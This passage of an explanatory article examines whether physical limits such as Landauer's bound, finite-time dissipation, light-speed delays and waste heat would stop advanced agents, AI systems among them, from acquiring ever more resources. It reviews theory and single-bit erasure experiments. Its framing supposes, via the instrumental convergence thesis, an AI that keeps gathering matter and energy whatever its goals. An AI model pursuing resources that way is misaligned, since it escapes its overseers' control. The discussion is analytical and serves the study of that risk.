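# Physical limits on computation and expansion, and whether they restrain advanced agents

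## The question and the physics it needs

Physical limits on computation and expansion are the bounds that known physics sets on how much information a piece of matter can hold, how much energy a machine must use to process it, how fast matter and signals can travel, and how quickly anything hot can cool. Engineers study these limits because some of them constrain computers. Astronomers who look for other civilisations study them because a very large civilisation would have to give off heat, which telescopes might detect.

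Physical limits also matter to people who think about advanced artificial intelligence, because of the instrumental convergence thesis. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out this thesis in 2012. It holds that agents with very different final goals would seek some of the same means, including resources. An agent in this sense is anything that picks its actions to bring about some result, such as an AI system or a whole civilisation. Whether an agent wants to prove theorems or make paperclips, more matter and energy would usually help, so the thesis predicts that it will keep acquiring both. But computing, moving matter between stars and keeping distant parts of a large system working together all take energy. The question is whether physics gives a capable agent a reason to stop acquiring more.

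If physical limits do restrain advanced agents, that would be valuable because the restraint would not depend on what the agents want. Sandberg (1999) begins *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, a survey of very large computers, by observing that the laws of physics bind intelligent beings whatever their motives, culture or technology. An AI with badly chosen goals would face the same physical limits as one with good goals. But a law can restrict what an agent can do without weakening its reasons for wanting more, and much of the disagreement is about this difference.

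### Energy, entropy and waste heat

Energy is the capacity to do work, and its unit is the joule. Lifting an apple by a metre takes about one joule. Power is the rate at which something uses energy, and one watt is one joule per second.

The power levels relevant to the question span many orders of magnitude. A human brain runs on about 20 watts and a single modern AI chip on 1,000 or more, according to *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026). The largest data centres, which house the computers that run AI systems, are reaching a gigawatt (10⁹ watts), enough for about a million such chips if none of the power went to cooling. The world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to an International Energy Agency (IEA) estimate reported in Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*. That averages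 about 55 gigawatts. World electricity use that year was 28,600 terawatt-hours, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026), or an average of about 3.3 × 10¹² watts. The fuel people burn for transport, heating and industry brings total human energy use to roughly 2 × 10¹³ watts.

The Sun gives out 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, the figure Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) use for their launch calculations in *Eternity in six hours*. That is about nineteen trillion times humanity's power use, a gap of 44 doublings. To use more than a tiny fraction of it, an agent would need something like a Dyson swarm, a large set of orbiting collectors that captures much of a star's light.

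Energy is never destroyed, but it becomes less useful as it is used, and entropy measures that loss. Entropy is roughly a count of the ways a system's microscopic parts could be arranged while the system as a whole looks the same. An engine can run on the temperature difference between steam and cold water. Once the two mix into lukewarm water, all the energy is still there, but far more arrangements of the molecules would look the same, and the engine can no longer run. Under the second law of thermodynamics, the total entropy of an isolated system does not fall, so a machine can create order in one place only by exporting at least as much disorder to another.

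The heat a machine must release to export entropy depends on the temperature of its surroundings. Temperature measures how vigorously particles jostle, and physicists count it in kelvin from absolute zero, which puts a warm room at about 300 K. When heat Q flows into surroundings at temperature T, their entropy rises by Q/T, so a machine that has to shed entropy S must release at least T × S of heat. This minimum is a hundred times higher in a room at 300 K than at 3 K, roughly the temperature of the faint background radiation that now fills space. The Landauer bound, the best-known limit in the subject, applies this rule to erasing one bit. A machine that erases a bit at temperature T must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant, or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 K.

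Every joule that a data centre draws ends up as waste heat, and the air or river that cools the building only moves that heat elsewhere. A planet can shed it only as infrared radiation, because a vacuum does not conduct heat. Under the Stefan–Boltzmann law, a perfectly black surface radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, or about 460 watts per square metre at 300 K. A one-gigawatt computer in orbit would therefore need about 2.2 square kilometres of such a surface. Zhu and Zhu likewise expect gigawatt orbital clusters to need radiating fins of several square kilometres. A radiator at twice the temperature could be one-sixteenth the size, but removing each unit of entropy would then take more energy, so designers have to trade radiator size against energy use.

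### Ceilings, charges and speed limits

Physical limits work in different ways, though people often speak of them as if they were all alike. A limit can cap a total, require resources for each step, or restrict how fast something can happen. Which of these it does matters a great deal for an agent deciding whether to acquire more.

A ceiling limits what an agent can get out of resources it already holds. Sandberg estimates that a solid ball of diamond would crush itself if its radius went much beyond 9,760 kilometres, somewhat larger than the Earth's. He also argues that limits on density and switching speed stop individual processors from becoming ever more powerful, so further growth has to come from running many in parallel. If anything, these ceilings make the next planet more attractive, since an agent that has got everything it can from one planet can do more only by getting another.

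A charge is the amount of a resource that an agent must use for each additional unit. Bringing one kilogram to half the speed of light takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁶ joules even with a perfect engine, which is as much energy as humanity uses in twelve minutes. An agent that sends out probes at that speed needs at least this much energy for every kilogram.

Speed limits make an agent's plans take longer. Nothing travels faster than light, so sending a question to Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun, and getting an answer would take at least about 8.4 years. The delay itself uses no energy, but it is a disadvantage if the agent insists on running its distant parts as a single machine, or if it strongly prefers having things soon to having them later.

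The limits also conflict. In Sandberg's survey, a compact computer is easier to supply with energy and has short internal delays, but its waste heat is hard to remove. Spreading the computer out solves the cooling problem but lengthens the delays.

Simple algebra shows when these limits would discourage expansion. Suppose every unit of a resource is worth v to an agent and takes c to acquire, both measured in the same unit, such as joules, and both the same for every unit acquired. After n units, the agent has a net gain of n(v − c). If v is larger than c, each unit adds the same gain, so the agent never reaches a point where stopping makes sense. If v is smaller than c, it never starts. A ceiling lowers v, so it can deter the agent only if it brings v below c. A speed limit slows the growth of n but doesn't change whether v is larger than c.

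Now suppose that holding n units costs an² in total. The next unit then costs about 2an, so the agent does best to stop at n = v/2a. With v at 100, it stops at 50 units if a is 1, and at 50 million if a is one millionth. The quadratic cost guarantees a stopping point, but we need to know a to tell whether that point lies inside the solar system or on the far side of the galaxy.

The resources an agent gains by expanding also depend on its reach, the distance over which it holds or uses resources. The volume within reach grows with the cube of that distance. If matter is spread evenly through that volume and the agent can use all of it, the gain grows faster than resource use that rises with the square of reach, so the agent gains more per unit of resources used as it expands. In a flat disc like the Milky Way, once reach exceeds the thickness of the disc, the material within reach grows only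 with the square. Gain and use then grow at the same rate, and whether expansion yields a net gain depends on their coefficients.

Returns can also flatten because of the agent's own goals. If an agent wants a fixed amount of something, the thousandth unit is worth less to it than the first, and having to give up even a small, constant amount for each unit is then enough to stop it. But its goal mostly determines where it stops. For physics to restrain an agent that always has a use for more, what the agent gives up for the next unit has to rise faster than the return on it, and exceed that return within a distance the agent could otherwise reach.

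### Where the coefficients come from

Since so much hangs on numbers like a, it helps to know how each one came about. Four labels are enough.

A derived coefficient follows from established physics and stated conditions. For example, relativity gives the figure of 1.4 × 10¹⁶ joules per kilogram directly from the mass and the speed, and better engineering will not lower it.

A measured coefficient comes from experiments on, or observations of, the kind of system it is applied to. Studies of cities have found that some quantities, such as economic output, grow roughly as population to the power 1.2, so a city twice the size produces about 2.3 times as much. Wong and Bartlett (2022), in *Asymptotic burnout and homeostatic awakening*, start from this exponent, which is measured for cities. They then suppose that a whole technologically connected civilisation would also have an exponent above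 1, a step they call a conjecture, so the exponent is not a measured coefficient when applied to a civilisation.

It has become, at best, an estimated coefficient, extrapolated from measurements to a machine or a scale that does not yet exist. Another example is the mass of Armstrong and Sandberg's self-copying machine for settling other galaxies. They estimate 30 grams by reasoning from acorns and other natural seeds, and take an upper limit of 500 tons, about seventeen million times as much, from an older and much more cautious design. Even if the energy per kilogram is derived exactly from physics, multiplying it by such an uncertain mass gives only an estimate of the total energy.

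An imposed coefficient is a number or formula that a modeller has chosen without measuring or deriving it for the system being modelled. *Against Grabby Expansion* (Sebastian, 2026), a self-published paper, simulates civilisations that are penalised for reach, and Sebastian describes the coefficients that set the penalty as "imposed rather than measured". Such a simulation can legitimately show what would follow if reach were penalised in this way, but the reasons to believe that it is must come from elsewhere.

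### Four answers

The literature contains four main answers to the question of whether physics discourages expansion. Several grew out of the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has seen any sign of other civilisations in such a large and old universe.

One answer is that the demands of expansion make expanding civilisations less likely to last. Sebastian argues that the energy an expanding civilisation needs rises faster than its reach, so it burns out before it gets far. Wong and Bartlett similarly argue that a civilisation whose growth keeps accelerating meets crises at shorter and shorter intervals, until it either collapses or gives up growth for homeostasis, the upkeep of a stable state.

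Armstrong and Sandberg argue that expansion would take few resources compared with what it would gain. They estimate that about six hours of the Sun's output would be enough to launch probes towards every galaxy that a probe could still reach. Bostrom expects that mature technology would make extra resources so easy to acquire that an agent would have reason to collect them even if each advanced its goals only slightly.

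A third view is that physics changes when and how an agent uses resources, but not its incentive to gather them. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) propose in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* that a civilisation which wants as much computation as possible would expand early and then lie dormant for a very long time, because the same energy would allow up to 10³⁰ times as much computation in a colder universe.

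Zhu and Zhu go further and claim that thermodynamics favours growth, because open systems tend to evolve towards larger flows of energy. Even so, they want humanity to keep its total heat output at or below today's level.

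## What theory proves about the energy cost of computing

Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued in 1961 that a computer must give off heat whenever it discards information. His argument needs little more than the definition of entropy and the second law of thermodynamics.

A box with one particle inside can store a bit, with the particle in the left half for 0 and in the right half for 1. Suppose the particle has Ω possible microscopic states, meaning combinations of position and velocity, in each half. If the bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the particle could be in any of 2Ω states, and the entropy of the device is k ln(2Ω). Resetting the bit to 0, whatever it held before, leaves only Ω states and lowers the entropy to k ln Ω, a drop of k ln 2, or 9.6 × 10⁻²⁴ joules per kelvin. Total entropy cannot fall, so the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least that much, which at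 temperature T takes at least kT ln 2 of heat.

At 300 K the minimum is the 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules given earlier, so one joule can erase at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits. At 3 K the minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²³ joules, but refrigerating a computer in a warm room doesn't lower the total energy needed. Even a perfect refrigerator needs 99 joules of work to move one joule of heat from 3 K into a room at 300 K, so the total is the same as at room temperature.

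A slow piston would reach the minimum. Removing the wall between the two halves lets the particle move through the whole box, and a piston then pushes in from the right until only the left half remains. A single particle in a volume V exerts an average pressure of kT/V, so compressing it from V to V/2 takes kT ln 2 of work, all of which leaves the box as heat.

A cleverer mechanism could not do better, because the laws of motion never take two different states of a closed system to the same state, as Charles Bennett, a colleague of Landauer's at IBM, explains in *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon* (2011). If the memory ends up the same whether it held 0 or 1, something else in the world must differ. Usually that is the heat in the surroundings, although Bennett notes that disordering some other object would also work. The same reasoning applies when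 a program can reach one instruction from two different places, because the machine then loses the information about which one it came from.

The Landauer bound is derived from theory and sets the same minimum energy for erasing the trillionth bit as for the first. By itself, it therefore gives an agent no reason to stop growing at any particular size.

### Computing without erasing

Bennett argued that a computer must dissipate energy only when it loses information, and that it can compute without losing any. Many physicists had believed that every elementary operation must dissipate about kT.

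Ordinary logic gates routinely lose information. An AND gate takes two bits and gives 1 only if both are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three input pairs. If the inputs are random and the machine keeps only the output, it discards about 1.19 bits. The Landauer bound for that loss at 300 K is 3.4 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

A controlled-NOT gate loses nothing. It leaves its first bit, x, alone and flips its second bit, y, if x is 1:

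| x before | y before | x after | y after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each output pair appears once, so the output determines the input, and applying the gate twice restores the original bits. If y starts at 0, the gate copies x into y. If y is already a copy of x, the gate resets y to 0. The Landauer bound does not apply to this reset because x still holds the information. Controlled-NOT gates alone cannot compute everything. The Toffoli gate, which flips a third bit only when the other two are both 1, can compute AND without discarding information. Given extra bits set to 0 and 1, Toffoli gates can perform any computation.

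*Logical Reversibility of Computation* (Bennett, 1973) shows how to make a whole program reversible. The machine saves every intermediate result as it runs, copies the answer into blank memory, and then runs the program backwards, which clears the saved results one at a time. It ends with the original input and the answer, and has erased nothing.

Making a program reversible by saving every intermediate result takes a lot of memory. A program with 1,024 stages needs room for 1,024 results, and its running time roughly doubles. Bennett published a compromise in 1989. The machine runs to the halfway point, saves the result, continues to the end, and then undoes the first half. It treats each half the same way, and each quarter, and so on. Every doubling in length then triples the work, so 1,024 stages take 3¹⁰, or 59,049, stage-runs, about 58 times the original number. But the machine never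 has to hold more than about 11 saved results. Dividing the program into more than two parts at each level cuts the running time but needs more memory. Bennett himself judges that a reversible program need not use much more time or memory than the original.

Reversible machines also have to run slowly if they are in contact with their surroundings. Bennett (1982) describes a "Brownian computer", whose parts move randomly with thermal motion and drift through the computation under a weak push. A weaker push reduces both the energy dissipated per step and the speed. If the program merges two paths, the machine tends to wander back along the wrong one unless it gets an extra push of kT ln 2 at each merge. Bennett gives the copying of DNA into RNA in living cells as a close natural example, since it is a chain of chemical reactions that can run in both directions.

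In principle, a computer could run fast without dissipating any energy. The physicists Edward Fredkin and Tommaso Toffoli designed one on paper that computes through collisions between hard balls, like billiard balls on a frictionless table. It would run at constant speed, but it would have to be completely isolated from heat and noise.

Real hardware of every design makes errors. Bennett's idealised computers rule them out by assuming infinitely high energy barriers, and he described the thermodynamics of error correction as a subject in its infancy. Landauer's argument does give a rough minimum for the energy needed to correct errors. An error is random, so a machine that corrects one gains random information that it must eventually erase. If a bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping at each step, noise adds about 2 × 10⁻⁵ bits of entropy per step, and removing it takes at least that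 fraction of the Landauer bound. Reversible computing could therefore cut the minimum energy by a factor of about 50,000 in this example, but it can't eliminate it as long as errors occur.

### Norton's objection

John Norton, a philosopher of science at the University of Pittsburgh, thinks this line of theory is unsound. In the late 1990s, he and John Earman argued that any proof of Landauer's principle must either assume the second law, and so add nothing fundamental, or rely on a new principle connecting information with heat, which nobody has justified. Bennett accepts that Landauer's principle is in a sense a restatement of the second law, but defends it as a useful one. The dispute makes little difference to the question of restraint, because a consequence of the second law still limits what an agent can do.

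Norton also objects to how the proofs use probability. *Too Good to be True* (Norton 2025) points out that the usual entropy formula applies to a particle that moves among its possible states. A particle in a working memory device stays where it is, and the probabilities describe only our uncertainty about its position. Suppose a bit has a 90% chance of being 0. The formula gives it an entropy of 0.33k, so erasing it should generate less entropy than erasing an evenly random bit. But Norton argues that the known erasure procedures let the particle move freely through both halves of the box, which generates 0.69k (k ln 2) whatever the odds were. In his view, the formula gives the right answer only when the odds match the proportion of time a free particle would spend on each side. They do match for an evenly random bit in a symmetrical device, so this objection doesn't change the standard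 figure.

A more damaging objection, if it holds, concerns thermal fluctuations, the random jostling of molecules, which can make a process at that scale run backwards. The odds that a step has finished, rather than been returned to its start by a fluctuation, are e^(ΔS/k) to 1, where ΔS is the entropy the step generates. A reversible step generates almost none, so it is about as likely to be undone as done. For odds of 20 to 1, a step has to generate k ln 20, or about 3k, which at 300 K comes to 1.2 × 10⁻²⁰ joules. Odds of a trillion to one would take about nine times as much. Norton (2010), in *No-Go Result for the Thermodynamics of Computation*, compares the 3k with the 0.69k of the Landauer bound. Since the requirement applies to any step, whether or not it erases anything, Norton concludes in *The End of the Thermodynamics of Computation* that reversible computing cannot do what Bennett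 claimed.

James Ladyman and colleagues had published a proof of Landauer's principle in 2007 that Norton rejects, and Ladyman and Robertson (2013), in *Landauer Defended*, answered him. The proof imagines a machine that erases a bit for less than kT ln 2 and connects it to a box containing a single gas molecule:

1. A wall divides the box in half, trapping the molecule on one side.
2. The memory device records which side the molecule is on.
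3. The molecule pushes the wall outwards, doing kT ln 2 of work with heat from the surroundings.
4. The machine erases the record.

If the last step took less than kT ln 2, the cycle would repeatedly turn heat from surroundings at a single temperature into useful work, which the second law forbids. Norton objects that the third step is impossible as described, because fluctuations would disrupt the slow expansion of a one-molecule gas.

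Myrvold (2020), in *Shakin' All Over*, gives a proof that needs no reversible steps. It tracks average amounts of heat, so single runs may fluctuate as wildly as they like. Let δ₀ and δ₁ be the entropy that a reset irrecoverably generates when the bit starts at 0 and at 1. Myrvold, a philosopher of physics, proves that

e^(−δ₀/k) + e^(−δ₁/k) ≤ 1.

If δ₀ and δ₁ are equal, each must be at least k ln 2. A designer can lower one below that only by raising the other above it. If δ₀ is 0.1k, for example, δ₁ must be at least 2.35k, which puts the average well above k ln 2. The proof assumes that the surroundings start in thermal equilibrium and that the device has no prior correlation with them. Myrvold also argues that other processes can be run slowly enough to bring their average dissipation arbitrarily close to zero.

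Myrvold and Norton (2023) then compared their results in *On Norton's "…Shook…" and Myrvold's "Shakin'…"* and agreed that the two are compatible, because only Norton counts the entropy generated by whatever moves the piston or changes the electric field. Norton's minimum therefore adds to the energy needed for computing, and it doesn't make it possible to erase a bit with less energy than the Landauer bound.

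The 3k of entropy per step does threaten the savings from reversible computing, though perhaps less than it first appears to. Norton's formula applies per step, so a single clock that advances a million gates at once would have to generate the 3k only once per tick. A Brownian computer reduces the number of steps further. Norton describes it as turning a whole computation into one long step, which generates entropy as the machine spreads out over its possible states and then falls into an energy trap at the end. For a trillion stages and 20-to-1 odds of finding the machine in the trap, that entropy is only about 31k in total. But the machine would be very slow, because a random walk needs about 10²⁴ moves to cover a trillion stages, which would take about 30,000 years at a trillion moves a second.

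### The cost of finishing in time

Bennett's machines and the processes in Myrvold's proof come close to the minimum only by running slowly. Finishing in a limited time takes extra energy, called the finite-time cost, which we can estimate with simple mechanics. Pulling an object through a fluid at speed v takes a force of γv, where γ is the object's friction coefficient. Covering a distance L in a time τ requires a speed of L/τ, so the work (force times distance) is γL²/τ, all of which becomes heat.

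Boyd, Patra and colleagues (2019), in *Shortcuts to Thermodynamic Computing*, derive the same dependence for a real computing task. Their memory device is a particle in an energy landscape with two valleys, one for 0 and one for 1, and a hill between them. The particle's exact position is uncertain, so they describe how likely it is to be at each point. They choose how these probabilities should change during the operation, then work out the forces that would produce that change.

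If the operation is very slow, the landscape can guide the particle while keeping it close to equilibrium, and the work is just the Landauer minimum. A fast operation needs an additional force to carry the probability along. In a thick fluid, velocity is proportional to force, so moving probability at velocity v needs an extra force of γv. Now stretch the device by a factor a and lengthen the operation by a factor b. All the velocities change by a factor of a/b, and so do the extra forces. Those forces act over distances that have grown by a factor of a, so the extra work changes by a²/b. The Landauer part doesn't change, because it depends only on the probabilities of 0 and 1. The total work is

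W = kT ln 2 × (H₀ − H₁) + (L²/τ) × F₁ × F₂.

Here H₀ and H₁ are the uncertainty in the bit before and after, in bits, and L is the spread of the particle's position inside the memory device. F₁ contains the friction and depends on the shape of the landscape, and F₂ depends on how much the probabilities of 0 and 1 have to change.

The most efficient procedure obeys the same scaling. Suppose we scale up the most efficient procedure for a small device to fit a larger one, but a different procedure is more efficient on the larger device. Scaled down, that procedure would be more efficient than the original on the small device, which contradicts our assumption.

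F₂ stays finite even for perfect erasure, so a machine can reset a bit with certainty in a finite time using a finite amount of energy. In the procedure Boyd and colleagues study, erasing a random bit dissipates about 29% as much energy as flipping a known one. For a bit with known odds of 90 to 10, the procedure first tilts the landscape until a free particle would show the same odds. Norton says the information formula requires this tuning.

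Boyd and colleagues also find that the dissipated work rises almost exponentially with the height of the hill, as does the time for which the device can hold a bit. Reliable memory would therefore require much more dissipation. But their procedure preserves the hill's effect on the particle throughout, so probability has to move quickly through the narrow gap. A procedure that flattens the hill first and raises it again afterwards need not dissipate as much. The dependence on L²/τ is therefore better supported than the dependence on the hill's height.

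A plastic or glass bead in water shows the size of the effect. By Stokes' law the friction coefficient of a small sphere is 6π times the viscosity of the fluid times the radius. Water has a viscosity of about 10⁻³ pascal-seconds, so a bead with a radius of 1 micrometre has γ ≈ 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ kilograms per second. Moving it 1 micrometre in 1 second dissipates

γL²/τ ≈ (1.9 × 10⁻⁸) × (10⁻⁶)² / 1 ≈ 2 × 10⁻²⁰ joules,

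between six and seven times the Landauer bound at 300 K. Taking ten seconds would bring the finite-time cost below the bound, and taking a millisecond would raise it to more than 6,000 times the bound. Small devices do much better. If the bead and the distance are both a hundred times smaller, γL² falls by a factor of a million, and the same energy is enough to make the move in a microsecond.

The derivation assumes that the particle moves in one dimension, that it exchanges heat with surroundings at a fixed temperature, and that its motion is overdamped, meaning that friction stops it almost at once when nothing pushes it. The bead meets the last condition, since in water it loses its speed in less than a microsecond, but a spacecraft coasting through a near-vacuum does not. The coefficient is well supported for the bead, because its form is derived and the viscosity is measured. One model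 of expansion applies L²/τ to a civilisation, which requires some other justification for the coefficient.

Even where the formula applies, it gives a quadratic cost only if the deadline stays the same as the distance grows. At a fixed speed v, the duration is τ = L/v, and the formula becomes

γL²/τ = γvL,

which is proportional to distance. Boyd and colleagues note that going twice as far at the same speed takes twice the energy, much as it does for a locomotive. Take the bead again, and move it a full millimetre. If it still has to arrive within one second, it dissipates 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules, a million times as much as before. If it keeps to 1 micrometre per second and takes about 17 minutes, it dissipates 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules, a thousand times as much for a thousand times the distance. The quadratic cost in the earlier algebra guaranteed a stopping point, but a linear one does not. An agent that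 is willing to wait longer for more distant resources would face the linear cost.

The extra energy needed to complete operations in finite time can be a reason to acquire more hardware. Suppose an agent has to complete a certain number of operations each second. With ten times as many devices, each can take ten times as long over an operation, and the extra energy for the whole workload falls by a factor of ten. The agent has to weigh this saving against the energy needed to build and maintain the additional devices.

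### Limits on speed and storage

Quantum mechanics limits how fast anything can compute, even without friction. Under the Margolus–Levitin limit, a system needs at least a time h/4E to change from one state into another that is perfectly distinguishable from it, where h is Planck's constant and E is the system's average energy above its lowest possible level. One joule of energy therefore allows at most 6 × 10³³ such changes per second, and a kilogram of matter, with all its mass counted as energy, at most about 5 × 10⁵⁰.

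The system must contain this energy, but the computation doesn't use it up, so in the terms introduced earlier, the limit is a ceiling and not a charge. Separately, Kobashi (2026) proves in *Thermodynamic Speed Limits in Isolated Quantum Systems* that certain changes in an isolated quantum system must generate a minimum amount of entropy, which depends on how far apart the initial and final states are. For a given pair of states, this minimum does not rise as the time available gets shorter, unlike the cost derived by Boyd and colleagues.

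Under the Bekenstein bound, a region of radius R that contains a total energy E, including the energy of its mass, can store at most 2πRE/(ħc ln 2) bits, where ħ is h/2π and c is the speed of light. For one kilogram within a radius of 10 centimetres, that is about 2.6 × 10⁴² bits. Jacob Bekenstein arrived at the bound in 1981 by imagining a box lowered into a black hole. If the box held too much information, total entropy would fall. Physicists have since proved a version of the bound in quantum field theory.

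Both ceilings rise with the amount of energy or matter an agent holds, so neither would discourage it from acquiring more. They are also far too high to constrain present-day computers.

### Which costs to count

Myrvold and Norton reached different minimums because they drew the boundary of the system in different places. The choice of boundary can even determine whether there is a minimum. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) shows this for learning. It divides the number of new bits about its environment that a machine has in memory at the end of a task by the energy used.

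Suppose first that the machine has a fixed amount of memory, which it reuses. It must overwrite old data to store new data, so the entropy of its memory does not change over a full cycle. Under standard assumptions about how the machine exchanges heat with its surroundings, it gains at most Q/(kT ln 2) bits of information, where Q is the heat it gives off. At 300 K, the limit is 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits per joule.

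If the machine receives n bits of blank memory from outside the boundary, and the energy used to blank them isn't counted, it can use controlled-NOT gates to copy n bits from its environment, learning up to n bits. Every gate is reversible, so the machine can give off arbitrarily little heat if it works slowly enough and Norton's extra energy requirement does not apply. Under those conditions, the number of bits it can learn per joule has no upper limit.

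This does not violate the second law. If the n bits held random data, setting them to 0 initially took at least n × kT ln 2 of energy, and counting that energy restores the limit. Takahashi and Hayashi also recommend reporting bits per second alongside bits per joule, because an operation that dissipates almost no energy takes an extremely long time.

Takahashi and Hayashi apply their accounting to two language models from the public Pythia family, one with 410 million adjustable parameters and one with a billion. The larger model predicts text better, which would save about 4.5 × 10⁸ bits when compressing a billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Training it took an estimated 4.4 × 10⁹ joules more, so the gain is about 0.1 bits per joule, more than twenty-one orders of magnitude below the limit for reused memory. The comparison is loose, because a test text ten times as long would have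 given a figure ten times as high. They acknowledge that the figure depends on the conventions chosen, and they attribute the diminishing returns of larger models to algorithms and engineering, not to thermodynamic limits.

An agent with a large stock of blank memory could put off erasing for a long time. But each blank bit can store only one bit of new information. To make that bit blank again without dissipating the minimum energy set by Landauer's principle, the agent would have to reverse the copying and lose what it had learned. To keep learning without erasing anything, it would need a continuing supply of new memory, and so of new matter.

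## What has been measured in single bits and in working computers

Nobody tested Landauer's argument directly for half a century, because erasing one bit can release far too little heat for an ordinary thermometer to detect. Experimenters eventually calculated the heat instead, from the filmed path of a particle and the force on it at every moment. Force times distance gives the energy that passes between the particle and its surroundings.

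### Erasing one bit

Bérut, Arakelyan and colleagues (2012), in *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle linking information and thermodynamics*, made the first test with a silica bead 2 micrometres across, held in water by a laser. The beam switched between two points 10,000 times a second, creating two energy wells 0.9 micrometres apart, and the bead's position in one or the other stored the bit. To erase it, they lowered the barrier between the wells from more than 8kT to 2.2kT, pushed the bead towards the right-hand well for up to about 40 seconds, and raised the barrier again. The average heat released fell as the cycles became longer and levelled off at the Landauer bound.

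At most about 95% of the cycles left the bead on the correct side. Erasure that sometimes fails discards less information, which lowers the minimum from 0.69kT for full erasure to 0.49kT at a 95% success rate.

Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014) achieved full erasure in *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap*. A camera located a 200-nanometre particle every 10 milliseconds, and a computer set voltages that pushed the particle as if it were in a landscape with two valleys. This let them use a higher hill between the valleys, 13kT, which the particle almost never crossed by accident. The average work, extrapolated to very long cycles, was 0.71 ± 0.03kT. They then repeated the cycle without tilting the landscape, so that the particle ended up on a random side and no information was lost. That took only 0.05 ± 0.03kT, which is good evidence that the energy in the first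 version went into erasure and not into moving the hill up and down.

Their results also show that faster cycles take more work. A 15-second cycle, about the time the particle needs to drift from one valley to the other, took 2.1kT, three times the bound. Getting within 10% of the bound would take a cycle of about five minutes.

Magnets, unlike beads in water, are practical memories. Hong, Lambson and colleagues (2014), in *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle in erasure of nanomagnetic memory bits*, erased an array of magnets, each less than 100 nanometres across, by sweeping a magnetic field over them for 20 minutes. The magnetisation lags behind the field, and the size of the lag gives the energy absorbed. They measured 6.1 ± 1.4 zeptojoules (10⁻²¹ joules) per magnet in one set of runs and 4.2 ± 0.9 in another, about 2.1 and 1.5 times the bound. They attribute the excess mainly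 to misalignments of about one degree among the magnets. *Quantum-enhanced Landauer erasure and storage* (2017) reports erasure close to the bound at much higher speed in a crystal of magnetic molecules, whose magnetisation can tunnel through the energy barrier.

A bit stored in a tiny beam can be erased faster than one stored in a bead. Dago, Pereda and colleagues (2021), in *Information and thermodynamics*, stored a bit in the position of a cantilever, a microscopic beam fixed at one end that vibrates about 1,270 times a second in air. Erasing the bit in roughly two-thirds of a second took 0.70kT of energy, within about 1% of the bound, and all 2,000 runs ended in the right state. Erasing it in a tenth of a second took only 10% more energy than the bound.

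Barros, Whitelam and colleagues (2026), in *Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure*, erased bits on a similar cantilever in times between about half a millisecond and 18 milliseconds. They trained a neural network on a simulation to choose how to move the valleys, then ran its procedures on the real device. For slow erasures, the extra work was inversely proportional to the time taken, as in the formula derived by Boyd and colleagues. The formula no longer held for erasures faster than about 2 milliseconds, the time the cantilever needs to pass heat to the surrounding air. The cantilever warms up in these fast erasures, which raises the ideal minimum from 0.69kT to about 1kT. The work in these fast erasures grew more slowly with speed than the slow procedures would have suggested.

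### Ordinary memory and a superconducting bit

Dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the main working memory of computers, can't reach the Landauer bound however slowly it runs. Shimizu, Chida and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Thermodynamic Constraints in Dynamic Random-Access Memory Cells*, using a room-temperature silicon cell whose electrons they could count one by one. A DRAM cell stores a bit as charge on a capacitor. Unlike the bead, the charge has only one valley, and its lowest point lies between 0 and 1, so a stored bit sits partway up one side. Opening the cell for erasure lets the charge slide to the bottom and release heat, however gently the rest of the procedure is done.

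In one series the charge started 3.7 electrons from the bottom. The energy released rises with the square of that distance, and their formula, which fits the measurements well, gives about 4.3kT, six times the bound. At that distance thermal noise would still put about two bits in a thousand in the wrong state. By the same formula, cutting errors to one in 10¹⁵ would take about 32kT, 45 times the bound. Commercial cells are much further above the bound because their capacitors are larger. A typical cell with a capacitance of about 10⁻¹⁴ farads and a swing of one volt would release about 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules, more than 400,000 times the bound. *Optimal control of bit erasure in stochastic random access memory* (2026), a theoretical study, also attributes much of the gap in standard chips to discharging capacitors.

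In October 2026, news outlets reported a superconducting memory bit that runs at about five times the Landauer bound, based on *Approaching Landauer's limit in a single superconducting vortex memory bit* (Fridman, Keren and colleagues, 2026). The bit is a vortex, a tiny whirl of current in a niobium film at 4.2 K, which can sit at either of two places a few nanometres apart. An alternating current pushes the vortex back and forth, and a magnetic sensor tracks how far its motion lags behind the push. This lag gives the work done.

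The lowest figure they measured for a vortex that hopped reliably was four times the bound, for a full cycle there and back. The figure of five comes from a simulation of erasure at 150,000 cycles a second. They had to simulate it because their method needs a steady oscillation and cannot perform a real erasure. They expect about ten times the bound at 250 million cycles a second but have not tested that speed. JNS's *Israeli research could pave way for more energy-efficient computing* also says that the experiment did not demonstrate erasure directly.

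At 4.2 K the Landauer bound is 4.0 × 10⁻²³ joules, so five times the bound is 2 × 10⁻²² joules. Even a perfect refrigerator would raise the total to five times the room-temperature bound, or 1.4 × 10⁻²⁰ joules. A large real helium refrigerator needs several hundred joules of work for each joule it removes. At 400 joules per joule removed, the total would be about 28 times the room-temperature bound. Amir (2026) notes in *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'* that refrigeration considerably reduces the bit's claimed million-fold advantage over today's chips.

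| Experiment | Device | Time per erasure | Energy | Multiple of the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bérut and colleagues | Bead in water | Up to about 40 s | Levels off near 0.69kT | About 1 |
| Jun and colleagues | Particle in a feedback trap | Extrapolated to unlimited time | 0.71kT | 1.02 |
| Hong and colleagues | Nanomagnets | 20-minute field sweeps | 1.0 and 1.45kT | 1.5 and 2.1 |
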